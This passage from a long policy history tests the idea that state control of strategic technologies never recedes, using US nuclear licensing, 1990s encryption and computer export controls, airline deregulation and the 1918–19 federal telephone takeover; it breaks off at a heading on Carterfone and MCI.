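The heaviest licensing controls arrived well after the Cold War rules had begun to loosen. Utilities ordered reactors in large numbers in the late 1960s, and between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent while its regulatory staff grew by 50 per cent. Walker and Wellock report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a report for a non-profit that promotes energy innovation, gives a much steeper rise, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. In both accounts, the delays began before the environmental ruling and the accident that people often blame for them.

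Part of the reason was technical. The new reactors were several times larger than any in operation, and AEC experts realised that a melted core might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the outside world, so safety depended on the emergency cooling system. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency coolant escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and hurriedly issued interim rules. The public hearings that followed took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

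In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC had failed to carry out the new National Environmental Policy Act. The ruling required the AEC to do its own environmental review of each plant, which added about two years to pending decisions. Public trust in an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power kept falling. In 1974 Congress split the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

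The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to the sharpest tightening of regulation. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, imposed stricter training rules and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The two units of the state's Beaver Valley plant show the combined effect. The first took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, from 1970 to 1976, while the second took 13, from 1974 to 1987.

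Three Mile Island fits Higgs's model well because an emergency led to a rapid expansion of rules and a permanent inspection force. Yet the pressure for regulation came from safety and environmental concerns, and the industry opposed many of the new rules. Some of the regulation later eased. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it focused on serious risks and relied less on detailed paperwork. In 2000 the NRC adopted an inspection system that graded problems by their importance to safety, and even a prominent former critic praised it.

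Congress and the president have pushed much harder to loosen nuclear regulation since 2024. That year's ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties, lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months and to set deadlines for licensing decisions. In March 2026 the NRC finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors, which Congress had called for in a law that took effect in 2019, and in July it proposed a broader overhaul of its rules.

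The Energy Department is backing pilot reactors on federal sites without prior NRC review and aims to have three running by 4 July 2026. A company that wants to sell power commercially from the same design will still need an NRC licence, and neither the department's approval nor a successful trial will be enough to get one. Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but warn that sweeping changes could slow the NRC while it adapts and reduce public trust in it. If the reforms work, companies will wait less time for a licence but will still need one.

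### Which version of the hypothesis fits

The strong version of the ratchet hypothesis, that state control of a strategic technology never falls, is wrong about ownership. Private companies now own power reactors, their fuel and the main enrichment businesses, all of which the government once reserved for itself. The 1946 act already required licences on top of federal ownership, and Congress later removed the ownership requirement, so licensing did not simply replace ownership. Licensing became heavier in the 1970s because of larger reactors, environmental law and an accident, so it was probably not the old monopoly in another form.

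The net version of the ratchet hypothesis, that control falls but stays above its pre-crisis level, holds trivially here because the nuclear industry did not exist before the war. Since control peaked in 1946, state ownership has fallen a long way in the civilian industry but not at all in weapons. Licensing increased until the 1980s and has since eased in places. Secrecy covers less than it did, but its legal form remains.

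The reserve-power version, in which officials keep the legal means to reimpose control, has stronger support here. Under section 186 of the 1954 act, the NRC can take back a company's nuclear material when it revokes the licence. If it finds the matter extremely important to national security or public safety, it can seize the material, or enter and run the plant, before following the usual procedures. But these powers apply to particular licence holders, and the government would need a new act of Congress to own all fissile material again.

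## Encryption and computer exports: limits overtaken by the spread of the technology

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, needs only mathematics and a computer, whereas nuclear energy depends on a scarce material that inspectors can weigh and guard. The United States licensed exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon for most of the 1990s, then dropped most of the controls in 2000. Over the same years it kept raising its limits on the speed of the computers that American firms could sell abroad. Both sets of rules relied on a threshold, either a key length or a computing speed, that the technology kept overtaking.

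### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had the most advanced cryptography largely to itself. Export controls began as a wartime measure in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and the Export Control Act of 1949 made them a broad peacetime power. Encryption products went on the Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of arms, which covers items "inherently military in character" whatever the buyer's purpose.

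The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report requested by Congress, gives two purposes for the export controls on encryption. They were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes foreign governments' messages harder to read, and to let officials learn how new products worked, because companies had to explain this to get an export licence.

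American law never restricted the sale or use of encryption inside the country. But most software companies preferred to maintain one version of a product, so the export rules weakened what Americans bought too. Netscape sold a version of its web browser with strong encryption in boxes and offered one with weak encryption for download, because foreigners could download the browser. Downloading was easier, so the weak version became much more common in the United States.

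A 40-bit limit on key length shaped these products. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, mass-market software with 40-bit keys could move from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The State Department could take as long as it liked over a munitions licence and refuse it on general grounds, and the company could not appeal to a court. Commerce reviewed a product once, and the company could then usually ship it without asking again.

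To qualify, a program had to use one of two named encryption methods, RC2 or RC4, and prevent users from lengthening the key. The State Department then sent the company sample data and a key, and the product passed if the company returned the data correctly encrypted. These conditions appeared in a departmental newsletter instead of the official register of regulations, so the public had no formal chance to comment on changes. The National Research Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Software for banking transactions could use keys of any length.

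### What a key length buys

Someone without the key can try every possible key until one produces a readable message, a method called brute force. Suppose a machine tests 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
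| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average the search succeeds halfway through, so the expected times are half as long. Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. At 128 bits the search would take billions of times the age of the universe, and a faster machine would not make it practical.

The speed in this example is close to that of a real machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built it to attack the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method that the government adopted in 1977 and that banks used worldwide. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the machine was an ordinary personal computer that controlled about 1,500 custom chips. In July 1998 it found the key to a test message in 56 hours, averaging 88.8 billion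 keys a second. This was a little lucky, because it searched only a quarter of the possible keys.

The project cost less than $250,000 and fewer than ten people worked on it, all part-time. A year earlier, the director of the FBI and the deputy director of the NSA had told a House committee that the government lacked the means to break encrypted messages by brute force. In early 1998 a senior Justice Department official told senators that decrypting one message with a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 computers more than four months.

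Attacks had been improving quickly even without special hardware. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, in a foreword to EFF's book on the machine (Diffie (1998)), pointed out that volunteers with networked computers solved the second public DES challenge in 39 days after searching 85 per cent of the keys, whereas the first group had taken about five months to search 25 per cent. EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs later broke a third message in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES* page.

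Shorter keys had failed earlier. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. EFF spent about three times as much on a machine more than 100,000 times as fast. This undermines the 1996 report's forecast that DES would be good enough for most purposes for about another decade because only the best-funded organisations could afford to attack it. EFF broke DES about two years after the report.

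### From PGP to the rules of January 2000

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Copies soon appeared on the internet and abroad, and later versions used 128-bit keys, far above the export limit. Federal prosecutors began investigating in 1993 whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then the program was available to anyone with an internet connection.

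The rules also treated printed and electronic copies of the same program differently. In 1994 officials ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but that a diskette with the same programs was a "defense article" and needed a licence. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this difference in 1995, when MIT Press published PGP's code as a book that readers abroad could scan or type in.

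The Clinton administration tried to accept strong encryption while preserving the government's ability to listen to calls. AT&T had announced in 1992 that it would sell a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, and officials feared a mass market in phones that the police could not tap. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with a classified NSA method. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen, an arrangement called key escrow.

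Almost every written comment on the proposal opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put the chip in its phone, and the Defense Department specified related cards in an order for 750,000 encryption devices. Despite this pressure through contracts, few private buyers bought the technology, because they had no reason to prefer a product to which the government held a key.

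In May 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended relaxing export controls on encryption but not abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit DES to become easy to export immediately and the key-length limit to rise periodically as technology improved. The committee thought that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge. The thirteen members with security clearances concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified material.

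At the end of 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules let companies export encryption of any strength if a third party could recover the key. Until January 1999, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they committed to developing it. The government did not restore the old limit when that period ended. A rule in the Federal Register (1998) created a standing exception to the licence requirement for encryption, and the government gradually allowed exports of strong encryption to banks, health providers and online merchants.

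Meanwhile, two academics had taken the government to court. As a doctoral student, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that he would need a licence for his paper, his source code (the human-readable form of a program) and his plain English instructions. After he sued, they said the paper had not needed one.

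In May 1999 a panel of three federal appeals judges ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) explains that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. There was no firm deadline for a decision once an application went to the president, and no court could review the outcome. The majority held that this was a prior restraint on speech, the same objection that *The Progressive* had raised over its hydrogen bomb article. In *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), an order of 30 September, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

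Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export it in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that national security could outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed three months earlier.

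Those changes appeared in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January. American companies could now export encryption of any key length to private buyers in almost every country, usually after one review. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could publish freely available source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Foreign staff of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States, according to the government's information service (USIA, 2000).

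### Why the government gave way

The controls on encryption had some success before they failed. Their stated aim was delay, and the National Research Council thought they had significantly slowed the use of encryption worldwide. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies built encryption into general software. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) rightly attributes the controls' eventual failure to industry pressure and the spread of knowledge through academic publications and open-source software, but it judges the earlier years too harshly.

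The evidence on foreign supply is mixed. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, yet the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. The committee reviewed brochures and manuals for foreign products and found a British one that accepted single-character keys and a Danish one that would lead many users to choose keys shorter than 40 bits. American firms had so far lost few sales to foreign products, but they could expect better ones to appear.

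Foreign governments influenced American export controls more directly in 2000, when the European Union was preparing to let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) states that the administration had promised not to leave American exporters at a disadvantage. The Bureau of Export Administration's next rule, in October 2000, removed the waiting period for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

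Industry had the strongest motive, since American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. The order of the concessions also suggests that organised customers mattered. Banks received special treatment first, followed by foreign subsidiaries of American companies, hospitals and online shops, and then everyone else. By 1999 more than half of the House had co-sponsored a bill to free encryption exports. The White House announced its new policy that September, before the House could vote on the bill.

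The lawsuits probably explain one part of the January 2000 rules, the separate and more lenient treatment of source code, which Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. The announcement came four months after Bernstein's victory, when the government faced a real risk of losing in the Supreme Court. But neither case concerned finished commercial software, which the courts might have treated differently, and the government could have freed source code while keeping limits on products.

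It is hardest to judge how far the security agencies changed their minds. Senior intelligence officials told the committee in the mid-1990s that better encryption would inevitably reduce what they could intercept, so they already saw the controls as a way to delay that loss. The new policy also served one of their interests by still requiring companies to submit most products for review. The agencies may have accepted the change for that reason, or the White House may have overruled them. The Commerce Department attributes the change to market demand and advances in technology, but an agency would find those reasons easier to admit than defeat in court.

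On this evidence, industry pressure did the most to end the limits, and it worked because foreign competition had become a credible threat. Litigation helped lift the limits on published code. The agencies' consent, or at least acquiescence, affected when the limits were eased and which ones survived.

### What survived

The government stopped using its controls to delay the spread of encryption but still used them to inspect products. Under the January 2000 rules, a company had to submit most new products for a technical review and could ship to private buyers after 30 days unless officials objected. It sent one copy of each review request to the Commerce Department and another to an address at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Many exporters also had to report their sales. Companies still needed a licence to export non-retail products to foreign governments, and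 the embargoes on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria continued.

Commerce later eased these duties. Since 2021, most people who publish encryption source code have not even had to notify the government, unless the code uses non-standard methods. This easing is the opposite of what the ratchet hypothesis predicts, but encryption is still on the Commerce list, so some control remains.

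The legal authority for the controls also outlasted them, for a time through an emergency power. The Export Administration Act, which authorised the Commerce Department's licences, expired in August 1994. For most of the next 24 years, Clinton and his successors kept its regulations in force by invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018.

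Congress never enacted the 1999 bill to free encryption from export controls, so the 2000 loosening rests on regulations that the Commerce Department could rewrite without a vote in Congress. This fits the reserve-power version of the ratchet hypothesis. The courts are an obstacle to any new limits on publishing code, but it is uncertain how large. *Junger* protects source code as speech but leaves room for a national security exception, and the larger panel never decided *Bernstein*. As with *The Progressive*, the government changed course before a higher court could settle the question.

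### Demands for access to encrypted data

Key escrow disappeared from American export policy, but police and intelligence agencies kept asking for a way to read encrypted messages. They now make these demands of the companies that run phones, messaging services and online storage. A 1994 law required telephone companies to make their networks open to wiretaps, but not to decrypt messages for which they had no key.

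The main American test came in 2016, over the work iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The county, which had employed the attacker and owned the phone, consented to a search, but the FBI could not guess the passcode without risking the loss of the phone's data. A magistrate used the All Writs Act, a general statute of 1789, to order Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple refused, arguing that such software would endanger every iPhone. In March the Justice Department dropped the request because an outside company had unlocked the phone, so again there was no precedent.

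Other countries wrote the power into law. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue a "technical capability notice", which can require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. The company may not reveal that it has received one. A 2018 Australian law lets officials order companies to help investigators, but not to build a systemic weakness into their products.

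In January 2025 the British government served such a notice on Apple, according to press reports the following month. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's online backups so that Apple cannot read them, and reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the setting from British customers in February rather than build a way in. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which rejected the government's attempt to keep even the existence of the case secret.

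American officials objected that the order threatened Americans' privacy, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to withdraw it. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the government had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users' data.

The British power is stricter than Clipper in one respect, because Clipper was voluntary. It also differs from the 1990s export rules, which limited what a company could sell abroad, whereas a notice limits how a company designs a service for customers it already has. Strong encryption is far more common than it was then. A government can order one large company to weaken its product, but a determined user can still download another program, much as foreign users downloaded PGP.

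Security agencies are also divided over encryption. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, the US cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the company carrying the messages cannot read.

### Limits on computing speed

Computers followed a similar course, but without a famous court case. During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to communist countries, which could use them to design weapons or break codes. In the 1990s the American rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and only machines above a set limit needed an individual export licence.

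A limit of this kind becomes stricter if nobody changes it. Suppose the limit is 2,000 units, a supercomputer runs at 20,000 and a good desktop at 250. If speeds double every 18 months, the desktop reaches the limit after four and a half years, and the rule then covers a machine on sale in any computer shop. Enforcement also takes more work, because officials have to trace thousands of small sales instead of a few large ones.

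In October 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told reporters that "it will be impractical to control" computers likely to reach the retail mass market. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer by the government's definition.

For about 50 countries that worried American officials, including China and Russia, the rules of January 1996 set the limit at 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. In 1997 Congress made the limits harder to keep up to date by requiring a 180-day wait before any increase. The White House nevertheless announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002, when it set a single limit of 190,000 MTOPS.

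Most of the change in these limits only kept pace with faster computers. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, the rate that the National Research Council used for computers of the same cost, it rose 16-fold in the six years from 1996. The civilian limit rose 27-fold, only about 1.7 times as much as computing speed. The military limit rose 95-fold, about six times as much, which was a real loosening. Counting each increase as a separate retreat by the state would greatly exaggerate how much it loosened control.

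The same reasoning applies to encryption, except that over time a fixed limit on key length weakens the protection an exporter may offer instead of catching more products. At the same rate of progress, an attacker in 2000 could search keys about 40 times as fast as in 1992 for the same money. Officials would have had to raise the 40-bit limit to about 45 bits to leave buyers as safe as before. Moving to 56 bits was a much larger step, equal to 24 years of progress in computing, and removing the limit for most buyers went further still.

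A government gains little security by forbidding computer sales it cannot stop. The argument for leaving a threshold alone is that a computer that helps a foreign army design a warhead remains just as useful after students can buy one. The Government Accountability Office objected in 2002 that the White House had not adequately examined what military buyers could do with machines below the new limit. American officials kept a limit for the fastest machines and in 2006 replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to the supercomputers of the time. Any rule that uses a fixed amount of computing to identify powerful AI models faces the same difficulty, since that amount can remain useful for dangerous purposes after it becomes too widely available to control.

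### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Export limits work better when other suppliers adopt them. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated theirs through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris that eventually had 17 members. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Any member could veto another's sale of the most sensitive goods, so the United States could block the export of a French computer.

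CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members closed it in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. The members still agree on common lists, but each decides for itself which exports to license, and none can veto another's sale. Controls among the allies shrank greatly after the Cold War but did not disappear, as the net version of the ratchet hypothesis predicts.

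The weaker body could still tighten rules. In December 1998 its members agreed to stop controlling mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits and other encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, but they also ended a general exemption for mass-market software that had let several countries export stronger encryption freely. American negotiators had wanted the exemption ended because it let foreign companies sell products that American companies could not. The United States dropped most of its own limits just over a year later, so the agreement did little to slow the spread of strong encryption.

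Wassenaar's lists change only by consensus, which gives Russia a veto over additions. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have increasingly worked around the arrangement. In September 2024 the Commerce Department imposed controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules.

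## Airlines and telephones: the end of price and entry regulation

For much of the twentieth century, regulators decided who could run an American airline or telephone company and what it could charge. Congress ended those powers over airlines in 1978, and an antitrust case broke up the telephone monopoly in 1984. Officials had defended both systems partly on grounds of national defence, so these cases count against the view that control of a strategic technology never falls. But the government has since added security rules to both industries and kept most of them.

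### How the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled flying

From the 1920s the federal government paid private airlines more to carry mail than the postage brought in, which helped the first passenger services start. During the Depression, airline executives and legislators came to see competition among small, weak carriers as destructive. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 set up the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) and directed it to develop air transport suited to commerce, the postal service and national defence. Michael Levine, a former attorney at the Board, traced the act to a draft by a lawyer for the airlines' trade association in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976).

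The sixteen airlines that flew the main interstate routes in 1938 kept them. Over the next forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board licensed no new national airline, although passenger traffic grew by roughly 14 to 16 per cent a year. An airline that wanted to join a route had to show that it would not harm the airline already flying it. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) reports that in 1958 one airline had at least 90 per cent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines shared at least that much on another 57.

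The Board could set a minimum fare, a maximum fare or the exact price. It generally approved the fare increases airlines asked for and rejected most discounts, on the grounds that they hurt competitors or favoured some passengers over others. It gave lucrative new routes to struggling airlines to keep them in business.

In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly between the Los Angeles area and New York for $79. The Board decided that the service would duplicate existing flights and gave the application low priority for a hearing. It later dismissed the application under a rule that applications lapsed after three years without a hearing. When World applied again in the 1970s, it proposed a fare of $89, and the standard fare was $174.

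High fares did not make the airlines rich, because the law let the Board control prices but not limit the number of flights on a route, so airlines competed by flying more often. Suppose a flight costs $6,000 to run, the fare is $100 and 600 people a day want to travel. Airlines break even on ten flights with 60 passengers each. If the Board raises the fare to $120 and the same number of people travel, a flight breaks even with 50 passengers, so airlines add flights until there are twelve. The airlines again make no profit, and passengers pay $12,000 a day more for emptier planes. Airline economists called this a "ratchet effect", a different idea from Higgs's. By the early 1970s, airlines were selling fewer than half of their seats.

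### Cheap flights inside California and Texas

The CAB's authority covered interstate travel. Airlines that flew only within one state escaped it, and in California and Texas they charged much less.

| Year | Fare under the CAB | Fare within one state |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Boston–Washington: $24.65 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $11.43 |
| 1976 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $44 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $22.50 |
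| 1976 | Dallas–San Antonio: $37 | Dallas–San Antonio: $25, or $15 at night and at weekends |

The 1965 comparison comes from an earlier article by Levine. The two routes differed in length by only 59 miles, and Pacific Southwest Airlines, the Californian carrier, flew the same type of modern turboprop as its eastern rivals. In 1976 one passenger could pay $22.50 and another $44 on the same flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, because the higher fare applied to tickets bought outside California.

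A few routes could have been unusual, so economists looked for broader evidence. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (1973), William Jordan compared Californian routes with those of the north-east and estimated that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 per cent lower without the Board. Theodore Keeler then built a model of what flights cost to run. Its estimates were within about 3 per cent of actual fares on the unregulated Californian routes. On 30 major interstate routes, 1968 fares exceeded Keeler's cost estimates by between 20 and nearly 100 per cent, and the gap generally widened with distance.

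California also regulated its airlines. According to La Mond (1976), its utilities commission had power over fares throughout the period, though it seldom used that power before 1965, and from September 1965 it also controlled which airlines could enter and which routes they flew. The 1965 figures and Keeler's cost estimates are therefore better evidence of what competition would do than the Californian fares from 1976.

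### Kennedy, Kahn and the act of 1978

A few years after the Second World War, James Durham, in *How Not to Regulate Air Transportation*, described the decision to regulate the industry as "irrevocable". Reformers were proposing major changes by 1951, without success, and in 1976 Levine still thought abolition unlikely. Airlines preferred a system in which they all struggled but survived to one in which some would fail, aircraft makers sold more planes when airlines flew them half empty, and members of Congress liked to provide flights for small towns. Passengers paid for this, but few knew it. The case closely matched Higgs's explanation of why controls persist, yet Congress abolished them in 1978.

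Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in early 1975 that publicised the high fares and the Board's odd procedures. Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, had drawn Kennedy's attention to the subject. President Gerald Ford's administration sent Congress a reform bill. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States* (1977), prepared at the request of Kennedy's subcommittee, updated and extended Keeler's study and reached the conclusion in its title.

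The Board also began to change from within. Under its chairman John Robson, it allowed more discounts and charter flights in 1976. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written the leading book on regulation, took over in 1977 and went further. That year American Airlines introduced "Super Saver" fares for people who booked at least two weeks ahead and usually stayed at least a week. Airline executives still defended the old system. In a 1977 debate in the magazine *Regulation*, Albert Casey of American Airlines credited it with building a network "second to none in the world". But the industry's opposition split, and United, the largest airline, supported reform.

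President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. It phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares by January 1983 and closed the Board at the start of 1985.

Borenstein and Rose doubt that any single cause explains the timing of deregulation. Inflation made high fares a political issue, the research was persuasive, and Kennedy and Kahn were effective. But Congress also deregulated trucking, natural gas and banking in the same period, which suggests a wider cause than airline politics. Higgs expects officials to defend the powers that a crisis gave their agency. The Board's leaders did not, and Kahn used those powers to show that the industry could manage without them.

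The 1978 act is also the clearest counterexample so far to the reserve-power version of the ratchet hypothesis. The loosening of encryption exports rests on regulations that officials could rewrite, but in aviation Congress repealed the power itself. No federal agency now has general authority to set domestic air fares or decide which American airlines may fly a domestic route, and restoring that authority would require a new law.

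### What happened to fares

The average price of carrying a passenger one mile fell by 2.0 per cent a year after inflation between 1978 and 1988, compared with 2.1 per cent a year in the decade before. Supporters of deregulation often quote figures like the first, but to measure the effect of the act, economists need an estimate of what fares would have been without it.

Shortly before deregulation, the Board adopted a formula that set fares according to distance and the industry's average costs. The Transportation Department still updates it. In 2011 actual fares were about 26 per cent below the formula, which Borenstein and Rose estimate saved passengers roughly $31 billion that year. They then show how much this estimate depends on its assumptions. The formula assumes that airlines fill 55 per cent of their seats, but in 2011 they filled 83 per cent. Spreading the cost of a flight over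 the extra passengers lowers a $100 formula fare to about $73, slightly less than the $74 the average passenger paid, so the saving disappears. Airlines were also already selling tickets at an average of 15 per cent below the formula in 1977, although the Board had begun to relax its rules by then. With that discount, the regulated fare would be $85 and the saving would fall by more than half.

The first of these corrections is probably too severe. Airlines under the Board flew half-empty planes because high fixed fares made this profitable, so deregulation caused some of the improvement in filling seats. Other economists credit deregulation with part of the industry's productivity gains, which the formula treats as if they would have happened anyway. However, passengers on a full plane get a less comfortable flight for their money.

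Some passengers also gained more than others. Fares fell most on long routes and stayed higher at airports that one airline dominated. Nearly a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare, because airlines charged business travellers and late bookers far more than holidaymakers. Forty-seven new airlines had started by 1984, but most soon failed or merged. Borenstein and Rose nevertheless find little reason to regret deregulation. The evidence that it lowered average fares is good, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

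### What the government kept in aviation

The 1978 act left safety rules in place, and the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft, license pilots and manage air traffic. Airports and the navigation system remain largely in government hands, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, regrets. Congress meant to end a programme of subsidised flights to small communities in the 1980s, but it still exists.

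Limits on foreign ownership of airlines predate the Board and have outlasted it. Congress introduced them in 1926 and tightened them in 1938. Foreigners may hold no more than a quarter of the voting shares in an American airline, and since 2003 the law has also required that Americans actually control the company. Most other countries have similar rules. Many governments sold their national airlines after the American reforms but kept the limits on foreign ownership.

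Federal control of passenger screening grew after federal control of fares ended. Airlines used to hire private companies to check passengers and bags. Two months after the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, which recruited tens of thousands of screeners within a year. About twenty airports now use private screeners again, but their employers work under contract to the agency and follow its procedures. Twenty-five years after the attacks, federal control of screening is almost intact, as the net version of the ratchet hypothesis would predict.

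Financial rescues had fewer lasting effects. In 2001 Congress offered airlines $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. In return for a guarantee, the government could demand warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price. During the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, it spent about $54 billion on wages at passenger airlines. It again took warrants, and it required the companies to avoid layoffs, keep up a minimum of flights and limit executive pay. The conditions expired, and in 2024 the Treasury sold the warrants for about $557 million. The government gave up the influence over airline management it had gained in the crisis, although the second rescue followed the model of the first.

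### The government runs the telephones, 1918–1919

Most countries treated the telephone as part of the postal service and owned it outright. The United States did so for one year. In July 1918 Congress allowed President Woodrow Wilson to take over the telephone and telegraph companies for the duration of the war, with a House vote of 222 to 4. Wilson had said that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike, but he used it six days after signing the resolution.

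*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had campaigned for public ownership since 1913. He and the heads of the War and Navy departments now argued that private wires might let military secrets reach the enemy. Burleson also expected that if the government ran the system well, it would never return it to private owners. Congress was wary of permanent control. A bill for it had died in committee a few months earlier, and the version that passed was to expire when the peace treaty took effect.

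Burleson soon lost his supporters. Many people had expected lower prices from an owner that did not seek a profit, but he introduced charges for installing a telephone and approved increases in local and long-distance rates worth about $50 million. State regulators went to court to block the local increases. The Supreme Court sided with Burleson in June 1919, which made the states more eager to end federal control. Telephone workers in New England had gone on strike in April 1919, and unions found the government a harder opponent than the companies. The system still lost money, and the government had to make up the difference.

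At hearings in the summer of 1919, AT&T (the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, whose Bell System dominated the industry), its smaller rivals, the state regulators and a union representative all asked Congress to return the lines. A document from the period in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library valued the Bell System at about $1.2 billion and described the cost of buying it as the main obstacle to keeping it. Congress voted to end federal control at midnight on 31 July 1919, more because the takeover was unpopular than because it was due to expire. If Congress had relied on the expiry clause, the government might have held the lines for another two years, because the Senate later rejected the Treaty of Versailles.

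Within a year, the federal government went from owning none of the industry to owning all of it and back to owning none. For ownership, the episode contradicts the net version of the ratchet hypothesis. But some of Burleson's policies survived. AT&T kept the connection charge, which it had wanted for years, and charging the same rate for the same distance everywhere, regardless of the cost of providing the service, became a lasting part of telephone policy.

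Janson and Yoo also argue that Burleson did much to restore AT&T's monopoly by encouraging rival systems to merge. AT&T's market share rose from below 50 per cent in 1907 to 80 per cent by 1934. One year of federal control can't account for most of that rise, but the government continued to support a private monopoly after it gave up the telephone system. In 1921 Congress let federal regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law.

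### Carterfone and MCI

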